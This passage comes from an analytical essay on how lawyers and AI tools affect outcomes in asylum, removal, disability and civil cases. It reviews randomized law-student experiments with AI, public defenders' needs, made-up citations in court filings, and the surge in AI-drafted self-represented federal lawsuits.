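*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) argues that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the case to a decision-maker. According to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, judges granted asylum to 54% of applicants in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta in decisions from January 2000 to August 2004, when the national average was 40%. Some of that gap comes from differences in who applies in each city. People from China had better chances than people from Haiti, for instance, and the mix of the two varies by city.

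Grant rates also varied with the judges' backgrounds. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), a chart based on the same study, shows that female judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%. Among judges who had worked for a nongovernmental organization, the rates were 64% for women and 43% for men. These are simple comparisons of averages, so women may have granted asylum more often partly because they were more likely to serve in cities with stronger cases.

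*Refugee Roulette* also found a strong link between having a lawyer and winning asylum. This finding is less reliable because the clerk randomly assigned only the judge. Differences between applicants with and without lawyers could explain part of the link.

Ryo and Peacock made the best attempt to study discretion and legal help together. They analyzed 1,906,832 deportation (removal) cases that 676 immigration judges decided between January 1998 and February 2020. The government always has a lawyer in these cases, but immigrants have no right to a free one, and only about 40% had any representation. Judges ordered removal in 79% of the cases.

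After adjusting for nationality, language, detention and other factors, Ryo and Peacock estimated how much lower the chance of a removal order was for people with representation. They then compared this "representation effect" across judges and circumstances:

| Circumstance | Effect of representation | Comparison | Effect of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female judge | 47.1 points | Male judge | 43.3 points |
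| Judge with 16 years' experience | 46.7 points | Judge with 9 years' experience | 44.8 points |
| About 3 hearings a day | 45.8 points | 1 hearing a day | 44.3 points |
| Democratic president | 49.1 points | Republican president | 42.0 points |
| Western courts (Ninth Circuit) | 52.7 points | Other courts | 42.3 points |

Selection almost certainly inflates the estimated effects themselves. When Ryo and Peacock compared only cases that matched on recorded characteristics, the effects shrank. Their forecasts also point to a smaller effect. They predict that if everyone had a lawyer, all-male judges would order removal in 71% of cases and all-female judges in 68%. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the table, since a 43-point average reduction would leave a removal rate of at most 57%.

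The comparisons across each row are more trustworthy. Neither judges nor lawyers control which judge gets a case, and earlier research found that the assignment of people outside detention had nothing to do with the merits of their cases. So even if lawyers choose strong cases, they should do so about equally for male and female judges. (The last two rows are less secure, because different people face removal in different years and regions.)

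In the model, slightly greater leniency could explain why the table shows a larger representation effect for female judges, even if they give lawyers' work no more weight than male judges do. Combining the 79% removal rate with a representation effect of 45 points implies that roughly 3% of people without lawyers avoided removal, compared with 48% of people with them. Those rates correspond to scores of about −1.9 and 0 in the model. A judge who adds 0.1 to everyone's score would rule for about 1 more in 100 people without lawyers and 4 more in 100 people with them. This would increase the representation effect by about 3 points, compared with the measured difference of 3.8 points between female and male judges.

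The same reasoning explains a surprising finding by Ryo and Peacock that judges differed more from one another in cases where the immigrant had a lawyer. Without a lawyer, almost everyone loses, whichever judge hears the case. A lawyer can make the case strong enough for the judge's leniency to affect the outcome. Ryo and Peacock are right that representation makes the disparities worse, but the extra disparity comes from people who now have a chance of winning. Judges may still differ in how they treat lawyers, since adding a separate term for those differences improved the fit of the statistical models. But with nearly two million cases, even a tiny difference would improve the fit.

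Ryo and Peacock also tested whether unsympathetic judges discount lawyers' arguments. They scored each judge's likely views from the judge's earlier jobs and the party of the president in office when the judge was appointed, and found no significant link between this score and the effect of representation. The score is crude, so the result does not rule out motivated reasoning. But if hostile judges routinely ignored lawyers, a study this large would probably have found some sign of it.

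Lawyers may also exploit judges' inclinations. Ryo and Peacock cite research by Miller, Keith and Holmes, who attribute much of a lawyer's success in asylum cases to tailoring the argument to the judge. One judge may care most about whether the applicant's dates are consistent, and another about conditions in the applicant's country. When judges differ widely in this way, it is more valuable for a lawyer to know the judge.

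Part of the effect of legal help also has nothing to do with discretion. If a person does not apply for asylum or some other form of relief, the judge has to order removal once the government has proved its charges. Someone who doesn't know they can apply will therefore lose even before a generous judge. If a lawyer or any tool gets the right form filed, the judge can choose whether to grant relief.

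More recent figures suggest that policy can matter as much as lawyers do. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Immigration study finds representation more than halves immigrant removal rate* (2025) summarizes an American Immigration Council study in which judges ordered removal for 26.9% of people with representation and 61.8% of people without it. But removal orders fell from 79.6% of outcomes in fiscal year 2019, under Trump, to 40% in 2024, under Biden. Neither comparison adjusts for differences between the people involved. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the attorney general can reassign or remove them, so their employer partly controls how they use their discretion.

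Heavy workloads may add to the differences between judges. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports widening gaps in asylum decisions and suggests pressure to finish cases quickly as a possible cause, though it found no definitive link. Ryo and Peacock quote an immigration judge who complained of having to put "quantity over quality". A judge with little time may lean more on first impressions, but may also depend more on a lawyer who can point straight to the facts that matter. The effect of representation is slightly larger on busy days, which fits the second possibility, although the model's explanation could apply here too.

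### Disability benefits

In the United States, officials first decide claims for federal disability benefits on the written file. Applicants they refuse can appeal and eventually have a hearing before a judge. Lawyers and other representatives have long been common at these hearings, and more recently they have begun to take on claims from the start. They earned $1.2 billion in fees in 2019, according to Hoynes and colleagues.

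Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, estimated the effect of having a representative from the start of a claim. More claimants won at the first stage, fewer appealed, and cases finished nearly a year sooner, but there was no detectable change in how many eventually received benefits. Representatives seem to have helped people win at the first stage who would otherwise have won on appeal, and to have discouraged some appeals that would have failed.

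This result is unusual because the lawyers helped people win sooner without changing who won. Winning sooner still matters a great deal to someone who is too ill to work. The result also shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on which outcome the researchers count. Representation would have seemed to create many new winners if they had looked only at first decisions, and to be useless if they had looked only at final awards.

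Many claimants who started alone would have found a representative before their hearing, so the study mostly compares early help with later help. It doesn't show that representation never affects a disability judge's decision. One reason early help could work is that the Social Security Administration publishes a list of medical conditions that qualify automatically if they are severe enough. A representative who gets the right test results into the file can have the claim decided on whether the person meets a published standard, rather than on an official's judgment of whether they can work. If this is why early help works, it works by reducing the official's discretion.

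Hoynes and colleagues estimated the effect of early representation from differences in how common it was across places and over time, not from random assignment. This approach avoids selection bias only if, after adjustments, claimants in areas where early representation spread quickly would otherwise have had similar results to claimants elsewhere, which is a reasonable assumption.

### Why no study settles the question

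The studies differ in what they left to chance:

| Study | Did chance decide who had a lawyer? | Did chance decide who heard the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and Teitelbaum | Yes, for the offer of a lawyer | No |
| Clarke and Koch | No | No |
| *Refugee Roulette* | No | Yes, in many cases |
| Ryo and Peacock | No | Not by a formal lottery, but apparently unrelated to merit |
| Hoynes and colleagues | No, but the study used local differences in availability | Not part of the study |

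An ideal trial would randomly offer lawyers to people whose judges were also chosen at random, then compare the effect of the offer under harsh and lenient judges. It would need to be very large because it has to measure a difference between two effects. By the arithmetic used for the housing trials, it would take about 78,000 cases to reliably detect that lawyers add 4 points with one group of judges and 2 points with another. If the difference were 10 points, about 3,100 cases would be enough. A trial of that smaller size could detect that lawyers have no effect with one group of judges and a large effect with the other, but it could not reliably detect subtler differences.

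### Knowing the law, or making the court follow it

*Elements of Professional Expertise* (Sandefur, 2015) combined 17 earlier studies, covering about 18,000 civil cases, to examine what lawyers contribute. It distinguished substantive expertise, meaning knowledge of the law and how to present facts in legal terms, from relational expertise, meaning skill at dealing with the people involved. Relational expertise includes an effect that requires no skill in the particular case, since a lawyer's presence may act as an endorsement that makes a judge take a poor client more seriously.

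Sandefur found that knowledge of the law explained surprisingly little of lawyers' advantage. If it were the main reason they help, they should help most where the law is most complicated. Instead, they seemed to make the most difference where the procedure was simple for a lawyer but not for anyone else, and where their presence led the court to follow its own rules.

That finding complicates both arguments about discretion. An eviction judge has no lawful discretion to ignore whether the landlord gave proper notice, and can do so only because nobody objects. Much of what looks like wide discretion in crowded courts may be a failure to enforce existing rules, which a lawyer can correct by insisting on them. Legal help could then matter a great deal in a court with strict but rarely enforced rules, and less in one where the judge is lawfully free to say no.

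Sandefur's conclusion calls for caution because most of the studies she combined did not randomly assign people to have lawyers. She therefore calculated bounds, the smallest and largest effects the data allow. Suppose 35 of 50 people with lawyers win their cases, as do 20 of 50 people without lawyers. If all 100 had lawyers, between 35 and 85 would win, because anywhere from none to all of the 50 who had no lawyer could win with one. By the same reasoning, between 20 and 70 would win if nobody had a lawyer. The effect of lawyers could therefore be anywhere from −35 to +65 percentage points. Further assumptions can narrow that range, but the narrower range is only as credible as those assumptions.

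Greiner and Pattanayak, who reviewed an unpublished 2009 version of Sandefur's work, admired the attempt but doubted it could succeed. They argued that the true effect could be anywhere within her bounds, not necessarily near the middle. They also objected that the underlying studies covered only cases that reached a hearing or a similar decision, a flaw shared by the 2006 Boston study. Sandefur's account of how lawyers help is therefore best treated as a plausible hypothesis, and her estimates of how much they help as very uncertain.

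Two other studies that Ryo and Peacock describe make the hypothesis more plausible. In one, Ryo compared similar immigration detainees with and without lawyers at bond hearings, where a judge decides whether to release them. Those with lawyers submitted more documents, made more arguments for release, and had better outcomes, but she found no evidence that the documents and arguments explained the better outcomes. This study did not randomly assign lawyers either.

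In the other study, an experiment, Quintanilla, Allen and Hirt gave people a realistic file from a sex discrimination case and varied only whether the claimant had a lawyer. Law students and lawyers saw the claimant without a lawyer as less competent and proposed a smaller settlement. Members of the public did not make this distinction, so people may learn it from legal training. If judges react the same way, a self-represented litigant who files an excellent AI-drafted brief could still do worse than a client whose lawyer files the same document.

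## How much does AI improve the legal work itself?

To help a defendant like Ana, AI first has to improve the legal work. The best evidence that it can comes from three randomized experiments in which American law students did tasks typical of junior lawyers, with and without AI. The experiments used models from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the gains in quality seem to have grown over time. Even the newest of these models is well behind the systems of late 2026.

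### Three experiments with law students

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested GPT-4 with 59 University of Minnesota law students in the summer of 2023. After watching about two hours of training videos, the students wrote four documents: a complaint (which starts a lawsuit), a contract with a house painter, a section of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client about a warning label. Half used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half used it for the handbook and the memo. The researchers graded the work on a 4-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

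| Task | Average grade without GPT-4 | Average grade with GPT-4 | Gain in standard deviations | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 0.29 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 0.43 | 32% |
| Employee handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 0.17 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.10 | 12% |

(The gain in standard deviations is the difference in grades divided by the standard deviation of grades without GPT-4.)

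GPT-4 clearly made the students faster, but the contract was the only task where the gain in quality was too large to attribute to chance. The differences between tasks may not mean much, because the same students used GPT-4 for both of the tasks where it seemed to help most. If that group was slightly stronger, that would inflate the gains on those two tasks and shrink the gains on the other two. The groups had similar first-semester grades, but with only about 30 students in each, some difference in ability is likely. Averaging the gains across all four tasks cancels out that difference and gives a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations.

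Where GPT-4 helped, it helped weaker students most. If two students' grades differed by one point on another task done without AI, the better student's expected lead on the complaint was 0.66 points when both worked without AI and 0.16 points when both used GPT-4.

The second experiment found broader gains in quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer AI tools against working without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI searches legal sources and bases its answers on them. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

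The students' work was considerably better with AI on four of the six tasks. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis itself on three tasks. Neither tool improved the contract, the task where GPT-4 had seemed to help most. This is another reason not to read much into differences between single tasks.

The published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that the tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. (An earlier draft gave a range of 34% to 140%.) These figures don't measure quality, since a lawyer who writes the same letter in half the time has doubled their productivity without improving the letter. Still, the tools did especially well on persuasive letters, which is encouraging for Ana, whose best hope may be a letter to the prosecutor.

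### Do the gains last without the AI?

Lawyers can't always consult AI, for example in the middle of a hearing. In the fall of 2025, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz therefore tested what happens when students lose access to it. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), gave about 100 Minnesota law students four linked tasks, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes:

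1. Read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and summarize the rule in a memo, in up to 75 minutes. Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, in up to an hour. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their first memo.
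4. Revise the second memo in 20 minutes. Everyone used Gemini.

The students who used Gemini wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they finished them faster. They also did better on the second memo, which they wrote without Gemini. The researchers had expected them to do worse on it because they would have thought less about the sources.

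In the American Arbitration Association podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that the advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first. He concluded that AI helped the students understand the law. A simpler explanation is that they had a better first memo to work from. The multiple-choice questions are a more direct test of understanding, and the study found no sign that using AI had harmed understanding. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a defense lawyer, who can take notes into court.

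The results of the revision task are harder to interpret. Students with weak memos often improved them with Gemini, while those with strong memos sometimes made theirs worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their careful wording less precise. But no comparison group revised without AI, and chance may explain part of the pattern. Every grade involves some luck, so a memo with an unusually high first grade would tend to get a lower one the second time even if the student had barely changed it.

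Percentage gains depend on the grading scale, so the 50% to 70% gain in the Gemini study can't be compared directly with the GPT-4 results. GPT-4's gain of 0.43 standard deviations on the contract was a rise of only 8%, because the average grade was already 3 out of 4. The Gemini study's gain was almost certainly larger in standard deviations too. For a 60% gain to equal only 0.43 standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be about 1.4 times the average score, which is very unusual for test scores. If it was half the average, for example, the gain would be 1.2 standard deviations.

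Current systems would probably produce larger gains. Choi and colleagues regarded their productivity results as a lower bound, partly because models were improving quickly and the students had little practice with them. But an experienced defense lawyer working in a familiar area of law may gain less than a student. In a report for AI as Normal Technology, Curl and colleagues argued that better models had not yet led to more reliable legal products, because adapting working methods and training users takes time.

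### Invented citations

AI can also make a filing much worse by inventing a court case to support an argument. By April 2026, one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified made-up citations, according to the updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* by Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025). Self-represented litigants were responsible for 803 of them, lawyers for 509 and judges for 16.

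These figures don't measure how often AI invents citations, because they leave out inventions that went unnoticed and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The total is tiny compared with the 20 million civil cases that start each year in the United States alone, but each incident can be serious. One judge complained of the "excessive time" spent on made-up citations, and a judge who finds one may trust the rest of the filing less. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, some banning AI-generated filings and others requiring people to disclose that they used AI.

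A citation to a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch. A defense lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that research tools from Westlaw and Lexis often did this. If asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity, for example, a tool might describe a ruling that the cited case does not contain. Cheong and her co-authors report that such tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time in tests, compared with 43% for GPT-4. The source of these figures is an evaluation by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*

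Those tests used older systems, so today's error rates may be very different. Tools that search legal sources can also limit these errors. In the second student experiment, people using Vincent AI made up no more material than people without AI, while o1-preview introduced some made-up material. But lawyers were still getting into trouble over AI use in 2026. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned after a 30-year career, having reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing.

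### What public defenders want from AI

The student experiments mostly tested writing, but public defenders want AI mainly for reviewing evidence. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cheong and colleagues interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator. Sixteen of the 17 were eager for help with the material prosecutors hand over, such as body camera video, recorded phone calls and documents. One described receiving 12 hours of video, perhaps 10 of them unrelated to the crime. Another had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Interviewees wanted AI to transcribe recordings, remove duplicates, and find moments such as an officer reading a suspect their rights. Three said their offices already used commercial tools for this.

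Finding evidence with AI could change outcomes in a way that better writing cannot, because it can give a lawyer new facts to show the prosecutor, such as a minute of video that contradicts the police report. The student experiments may therefore leave out much of AI's value in criminal defense.

Many of the defenders said that legal research and writing was a fairly small part of their job, and that they usually adapted motions already circulating in their office. Social work, such as getting a client into a drug program, seemed to help shorten sentences in the Bronx, but the defenders saw even less use for AI there and wanted more social workers instead.

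Most participants (59%) had never used AI for their work. Their main worry was confidentiality, and none would put identifying information about a client into a system without formal approval. Two participants said that prosecutors provide some sensitive evidence only if the defense agrees not to submit it to AI systems, which rules out even using AI to transcribe it.

Cost was another barrier. One private lawyer who took public defense cases could not afford a subscription to Westlaw, let alone an AI tool. Some offices also restricted which tools their lawyers could use, and nine participants found the output unhelpful or unreliable. Better models are most likely to reduce that last problem, because improving a model doesn't make a tool confidential or affordable.

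The sample was small and far from random. Cheong and colleagues contacted more than 150 lawyers directly, few responded, and six of the participants were law professors. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of barriers exist than of how common they are.

### A search tool in New Jersey

The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender tried to address the problems of confidentiality and reliability. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how experienced defenders first put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Although it had relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems, including invented citations, missed legal nuances, and padding.

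The office and researchers at Princeton University then built a search engine instead. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) launched the tool, called the OPD Resource Library, in July. It covers about 3,000 of the office's briefs, plus internal documents and official directives, all held on the state's own systems. A defender types a question, and the tool finds relevant passages in past briefs. AI summarizes the issue and facts for each one, and the defender can check the highlighted passage in the original document. The tool gives lawyers arguments to reuse in their drafts, but it doesn't write new ones.

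In three rounds of testing, defenders submitted 194 searches and judged 66% of the passages they reviewed to be relevant. An irrelevant passage wastes a few seconds, which is less serious than a drafting tool inventing a case that may end up in a brief.

Some failures were more serious. One defender searched for "reverse 404b", which means using evidence of someone else's past acts to show that the defendant is innocent. The tool returned only passages about the standard rule, which prosecutors typically use to introduce a defendant's own past acts. A lawyer who didn't know the difference could have taken the wrong argument from those passages.

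In *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report that the head of the New Jersey office says its lawyers now have more time to spend with clients. That is plausible, and the tool gives every lawyer the kind of shared knowledge that may have helped San Francisco's public defenders. But the researchers tested whether the search results were relevant, not how much time lawyers saved or whether clients got better outcomes.

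### Statistics for California courts

AI can also help defense lawyers produce statistical evidence they could not otherwise afford. In 1987, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that statistics showing racial disparities across the system were not enough to overturn a sentence, because defendants had to prove intentional discrimination in their own case. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejected that approach and lets defendants challenge a charge or sentence by showing that people of their race were treated more severely than others in a similar situation in the same county. But few defense lawyers know enough statistics to show this, and many cannot afford to hire someone who does.

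*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free tool that uses 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer might select everyone in prison for robbery with a firearm in Contra Costa County. Conventional software then calculates whether Black people in that group were more likely than White people to receive a particular sentence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini only turns the results into a written report, because language models often make mistakes when they do the statistics themselves. Komarla, who founded Redo.io, estimates that the process takes about an hour, while a traditional analysis takes weeks or months and costs thousands of dollars.

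Human evaluators with some training in statistics gave 30 of these reports an average score of 0.76 out of 1, and an AI evaluator gave them 0.71. The reports always attributed disparities to the justice system rather than to a racial group's supposed criminality. They were weak at explaining the limits of small samples, where the human scores averaged about 0.6, and a prosecutor's expert would probably attack that weakness.

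Even a perfect report might not win many cases yet. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after hearing evidence. The defendants lost two, because the courts rejected the expert's method and faulted the defense for not giving examples of people charged differently for similar conduct. Better writing would not have fixed either problem. The law also gives judges considerable discretion to decide which defendants count as similar and how large a disparity must be.

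### Graders are not judges

In all three student experiments, graders scored the documents, and no judge used them to decide a case. A grader reads the whole document and looks for the qualities listed in a rubric, but a judge may skim it, or decide before reading it, as some of the Boston hearing officers did. The graders also never saw a reply from the other side. AI improved organization and professionalism, which can make a brief more pleasant to read without changing the result.

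It is also hard to say what makes a legal document better. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that there is no single correct way to write a legal filing, because reasonable people disagree about strategy. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a researcher describes grading such work either by checking it against a list of required points or by asking an expert which of two versions is better. The second method seems closer to measuring persuasion, but a judge decides between two sides and may rule the same way whichever version of a brief they read.

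A gain in grades can't be converted directly into a gain in case outcomes. If AI improves students' writing by one standard deviation, it won't necessarily raise dismissals by the 2.4 percentage points found for lawyer value-added in Travis County. Value-added also reflects bargaining and reputation, which better documents may not change.

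## Do people who represent themselves with AI do better in court?

Two 2026 studies of real lawsuits, rather than graded exercises, show that far more people now sue without a lawyer than before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Neither shows that these people win more often. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts since late 2004. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used about 2.8 million filings and the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. Both studies exclude prisoners' cases.

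Suing without a lawyer is unusually hard in federal court. Filing costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and a judge can dismiss a complaint whose facts don't make the claim plausible. State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, often under simpler rules, so AI might help more there.

### A surge of plaintiffs

For nearly two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases involved people without lawyers. The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year ending September 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases grew from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

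Plaintiffs account for all of the increase. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The self-represented share grew most in the types of cases where people already often sued without a lawyer, such as civil rights and employment disputes, and barely changed in specialized fields such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before ChatGPT.

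To check whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019–22 and 66 of the 800 from 2023–26. The flagged share reached 18% in early 2026. But the sample includes complaints from both self-represented plaintiffs and lawyers, and it probably overrepresents lawyers because they are among the main contributors to the archive it came from.

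Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory". He ranked each complaint on three features typical of AI text: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if its average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the useful figure is the increase. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

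Neither method can identify people who asked AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, and both may miss AI text that was heavily edited. The flagged complaints therefore come mostly from people who pasted in AI text with few changes. If careful users get better results, their cases are counted as unflagged, which makes AI look less helpful than it is.

### What happened to the cases

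Many recent cases are unfinished, which can distort a comparison of outcomes. If judges dismiss half of all cases after 4 months and the other half settle after 16, a researcher who looks only at finished cases filed in the last 6 months will find that all of them were dismissed.

Shah and Levy deal with this by giving every case the same 180 days. They drop cases filed too recently to have had that long, and count only outcomes within the 180 days. The shares changed little:

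| Outcome within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The fixed 180-day window makes the periods comparable, but it covers only cases that end quickly. The reported counts imply that roughly a third of self-represented cases ended in one of these four ways within that time. The rest probably include many of the stronger cases, since a case that survives a motion to dismiss can go on for years.

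The overall speed of cases did not change, but activity in them increased. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 23.3 entries in the court's log (filings, orders and scheduled events) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. In cases where both sides had lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. So both kinds of case now take more of a court's time, without any clear change in outcomes.

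Cohen-Sasson instead compared flagged and unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. The table covers complaints that were not on a standard form.

| | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
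| Plaintiff won, if either side won a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row is almost worthless as evidence. Only 47 flagged cases and 333 unflagged ones ended in a judgment for one side, so the percentages represent 3 wins and 28 wins. With 3 wins in 47 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 17%. AI could have doubled these plaintiffs' chances or cut them by three quarters without this comparison revealing it. (These win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they leave out settlements and dismissals.)

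The dismissal gap is based on far more cases, 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged, and is too large to attribute to chance. But Cohen-Sasson counted only finished cases and did not follow each one for the same length of time. AI drafting became more common every year, so the flagged complaints are more recent on average, and a recent case that has already finished is more likely to have ended in a quick dismissal.

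In the earlier example, suppose that 60 of 100 flagged cases are recent, compared with 40 of 100 unflagged ones, and that AI makes no difference to the outcome. Of the flagged cases, 70 will have finished, 50 of them (71%) by dismissal. Of the unflagged cases, 80 will have finished, 50 of them (63%) by dismissal. This 9-point gap is slightly larger than the real one, even though AI has no effect in the example. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that quick endings may be over-represented in his data. Comparing flagged and unflagged complaints from the same quarter, with the same follow-up time, would show how much of the real gap remains.

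If some of it is real, the extra citations may help explain why. At this stage, a federal judge asks whether the alleged facts support a plausible claim. AI can easily supply more case law, but it can't include what the plaintiff's supervisor said on the day of the firing unless the plaintiff thinks to mention it, whereas a lawyer would ask. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes the related argument that good scores on legal reasoning tests are weak evidence of how well a model will serve people without lawyers, because they type in such different things from what a lawyer would.

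### Is AI the cause?

Neither study can show that AI caused the surge or changed anyone's result. Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so Shah and Levy can only compare against earlier years, not against a group without access. Cohen-Sasson compares plaintiffs who used AI with those who didn't, but the plaintiffs chose whether to use it, so selection is again a problem.

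The most detailed criticism is Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Jason Tashea's reply to Shah and Levy's paper. Tashea accepts that people are using AI to write their filings, but argues that economic distress and a retreat by federal agencies could explain the surge at least as well. He also distrusts AI detectors and thinks Shah and Levy ignored signs that self-represented litigants were getting better results. The data in the two studies allow a partial test of each point.

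The number of self-represented defendants fell, which counts against Tashea's economic argument that rising household debt leads to more lawsuits against people who can't afford a lawyer. Hardship could still create self-represented plaintiffs, such as workers who lose their jobs and can't pay a lawyer to bring a case, but then more of them should be asking the court to waive the filing fee because they are poor. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Applied to his filing counts, those rates imply that cases with a waiver grew by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%.

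The timing doesn't fit well either. Tashea writes that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the case-level records that Shah and Levy used, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, 12.5% in 2021, 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025. (These figures are higher than the headline ones, which come from a separate table that the courts publish.) So the rise up to 2022 only reversed a pandemic dip, and most of the increase came later.

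His better evidence comes from the last recession, when he reports that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* uses the courts' own figures and gives a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Filings did increase around that time, since more than a third of federal districts had their pre-ChatGPT record between 2009 and 2013. But even a 42% rise is only about half the recent one, which took self-represented cases 79% above their earlier average. Cases in which both sides had lawyers rose by about 7% on the same measure, so a general increase in disputes can't explain much of the recent rise.

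The retreat of federal enforcement is a more plausible explanation for 2025. According to Tashea, by October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost 70% of its attorneys. People whose complaints an agency would once have pursued may have had to sue for themselves. This can't explain the 45% or so of the increase that happened by September 2024, under the previous administration. But the rest came in a fiscal year that fell mostly after the change of government, and civil rights was one of the categories that grew most, so enforcement policy could account for a good part of the remaining increase.

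Self-represented cases are also rising outside the United States. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 such cases to judges in the year to mid-2026, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). American politics can't explain this increase, but the court's figures don't link it to AI either.

Tashea's objection to the detectors is only partly right. He points out that Pangram's benchmark did not include legal text, and that such tools tend to flag people who are not native English speakers. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 did test detection on legal text, and only one was a false alarm. Self-represented plaintiffs wrote too few of the 800 to show that the false alarm rate is as low for them. If detectors also miss paraphrased AI text, as Tashea worries, then people use AI more than Shah and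 Levy report. Stanford researchers found that general-purpose detectors work poorly on legal documents, so they calibrated their own for California's state courts. More than a third of this year's lawsuits in two counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't show whether AI caused the rise in self-representation because, as Tashea told Law360 Pulse, someone who used AI to write a complaint might have gone to court without it. But the rise has been gradual, started after ChatGPT's release, appears almost everywhere, and is concentrated among plaintiffs in cases that depend on paperwork. We would expect this pattern if AI made drafting easier. AI probably explains much of the rise, though nobody has measured how much.

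Tashea's point about better results is weaker. He notes that losses fell by 6 percentage points and settlements rose by 3, but leaves out that dismissals also rose by 3. A plaintiff usually gets nothing from either a loss or a dismissal, and their combined share fell only from 79% to 76%.

Even that small improvement may come from a drop in the share of cases involving self-represented defendants, from about 22% before AI to 11% in 2025. When such a defendant fails, the court enters a judgment against them, which counts as a loss, but when a plaintiff fails, the judge usually dismisses the case. A smaller share of defendants would therefore mean fewer losses and more dismissals, even if nobody's chances had changed. Shah and Levy do not report outcomes separately for the two sides, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the shift this explains.

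### Success per case and total successes

AI may have helped some people who represent themselves even if their success rate stayed constant. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900 by the second quarter of 2025. About 75% of that increase came from twice as many cases ending within 180 days, and the rest came from a slightly higher settlement rate.

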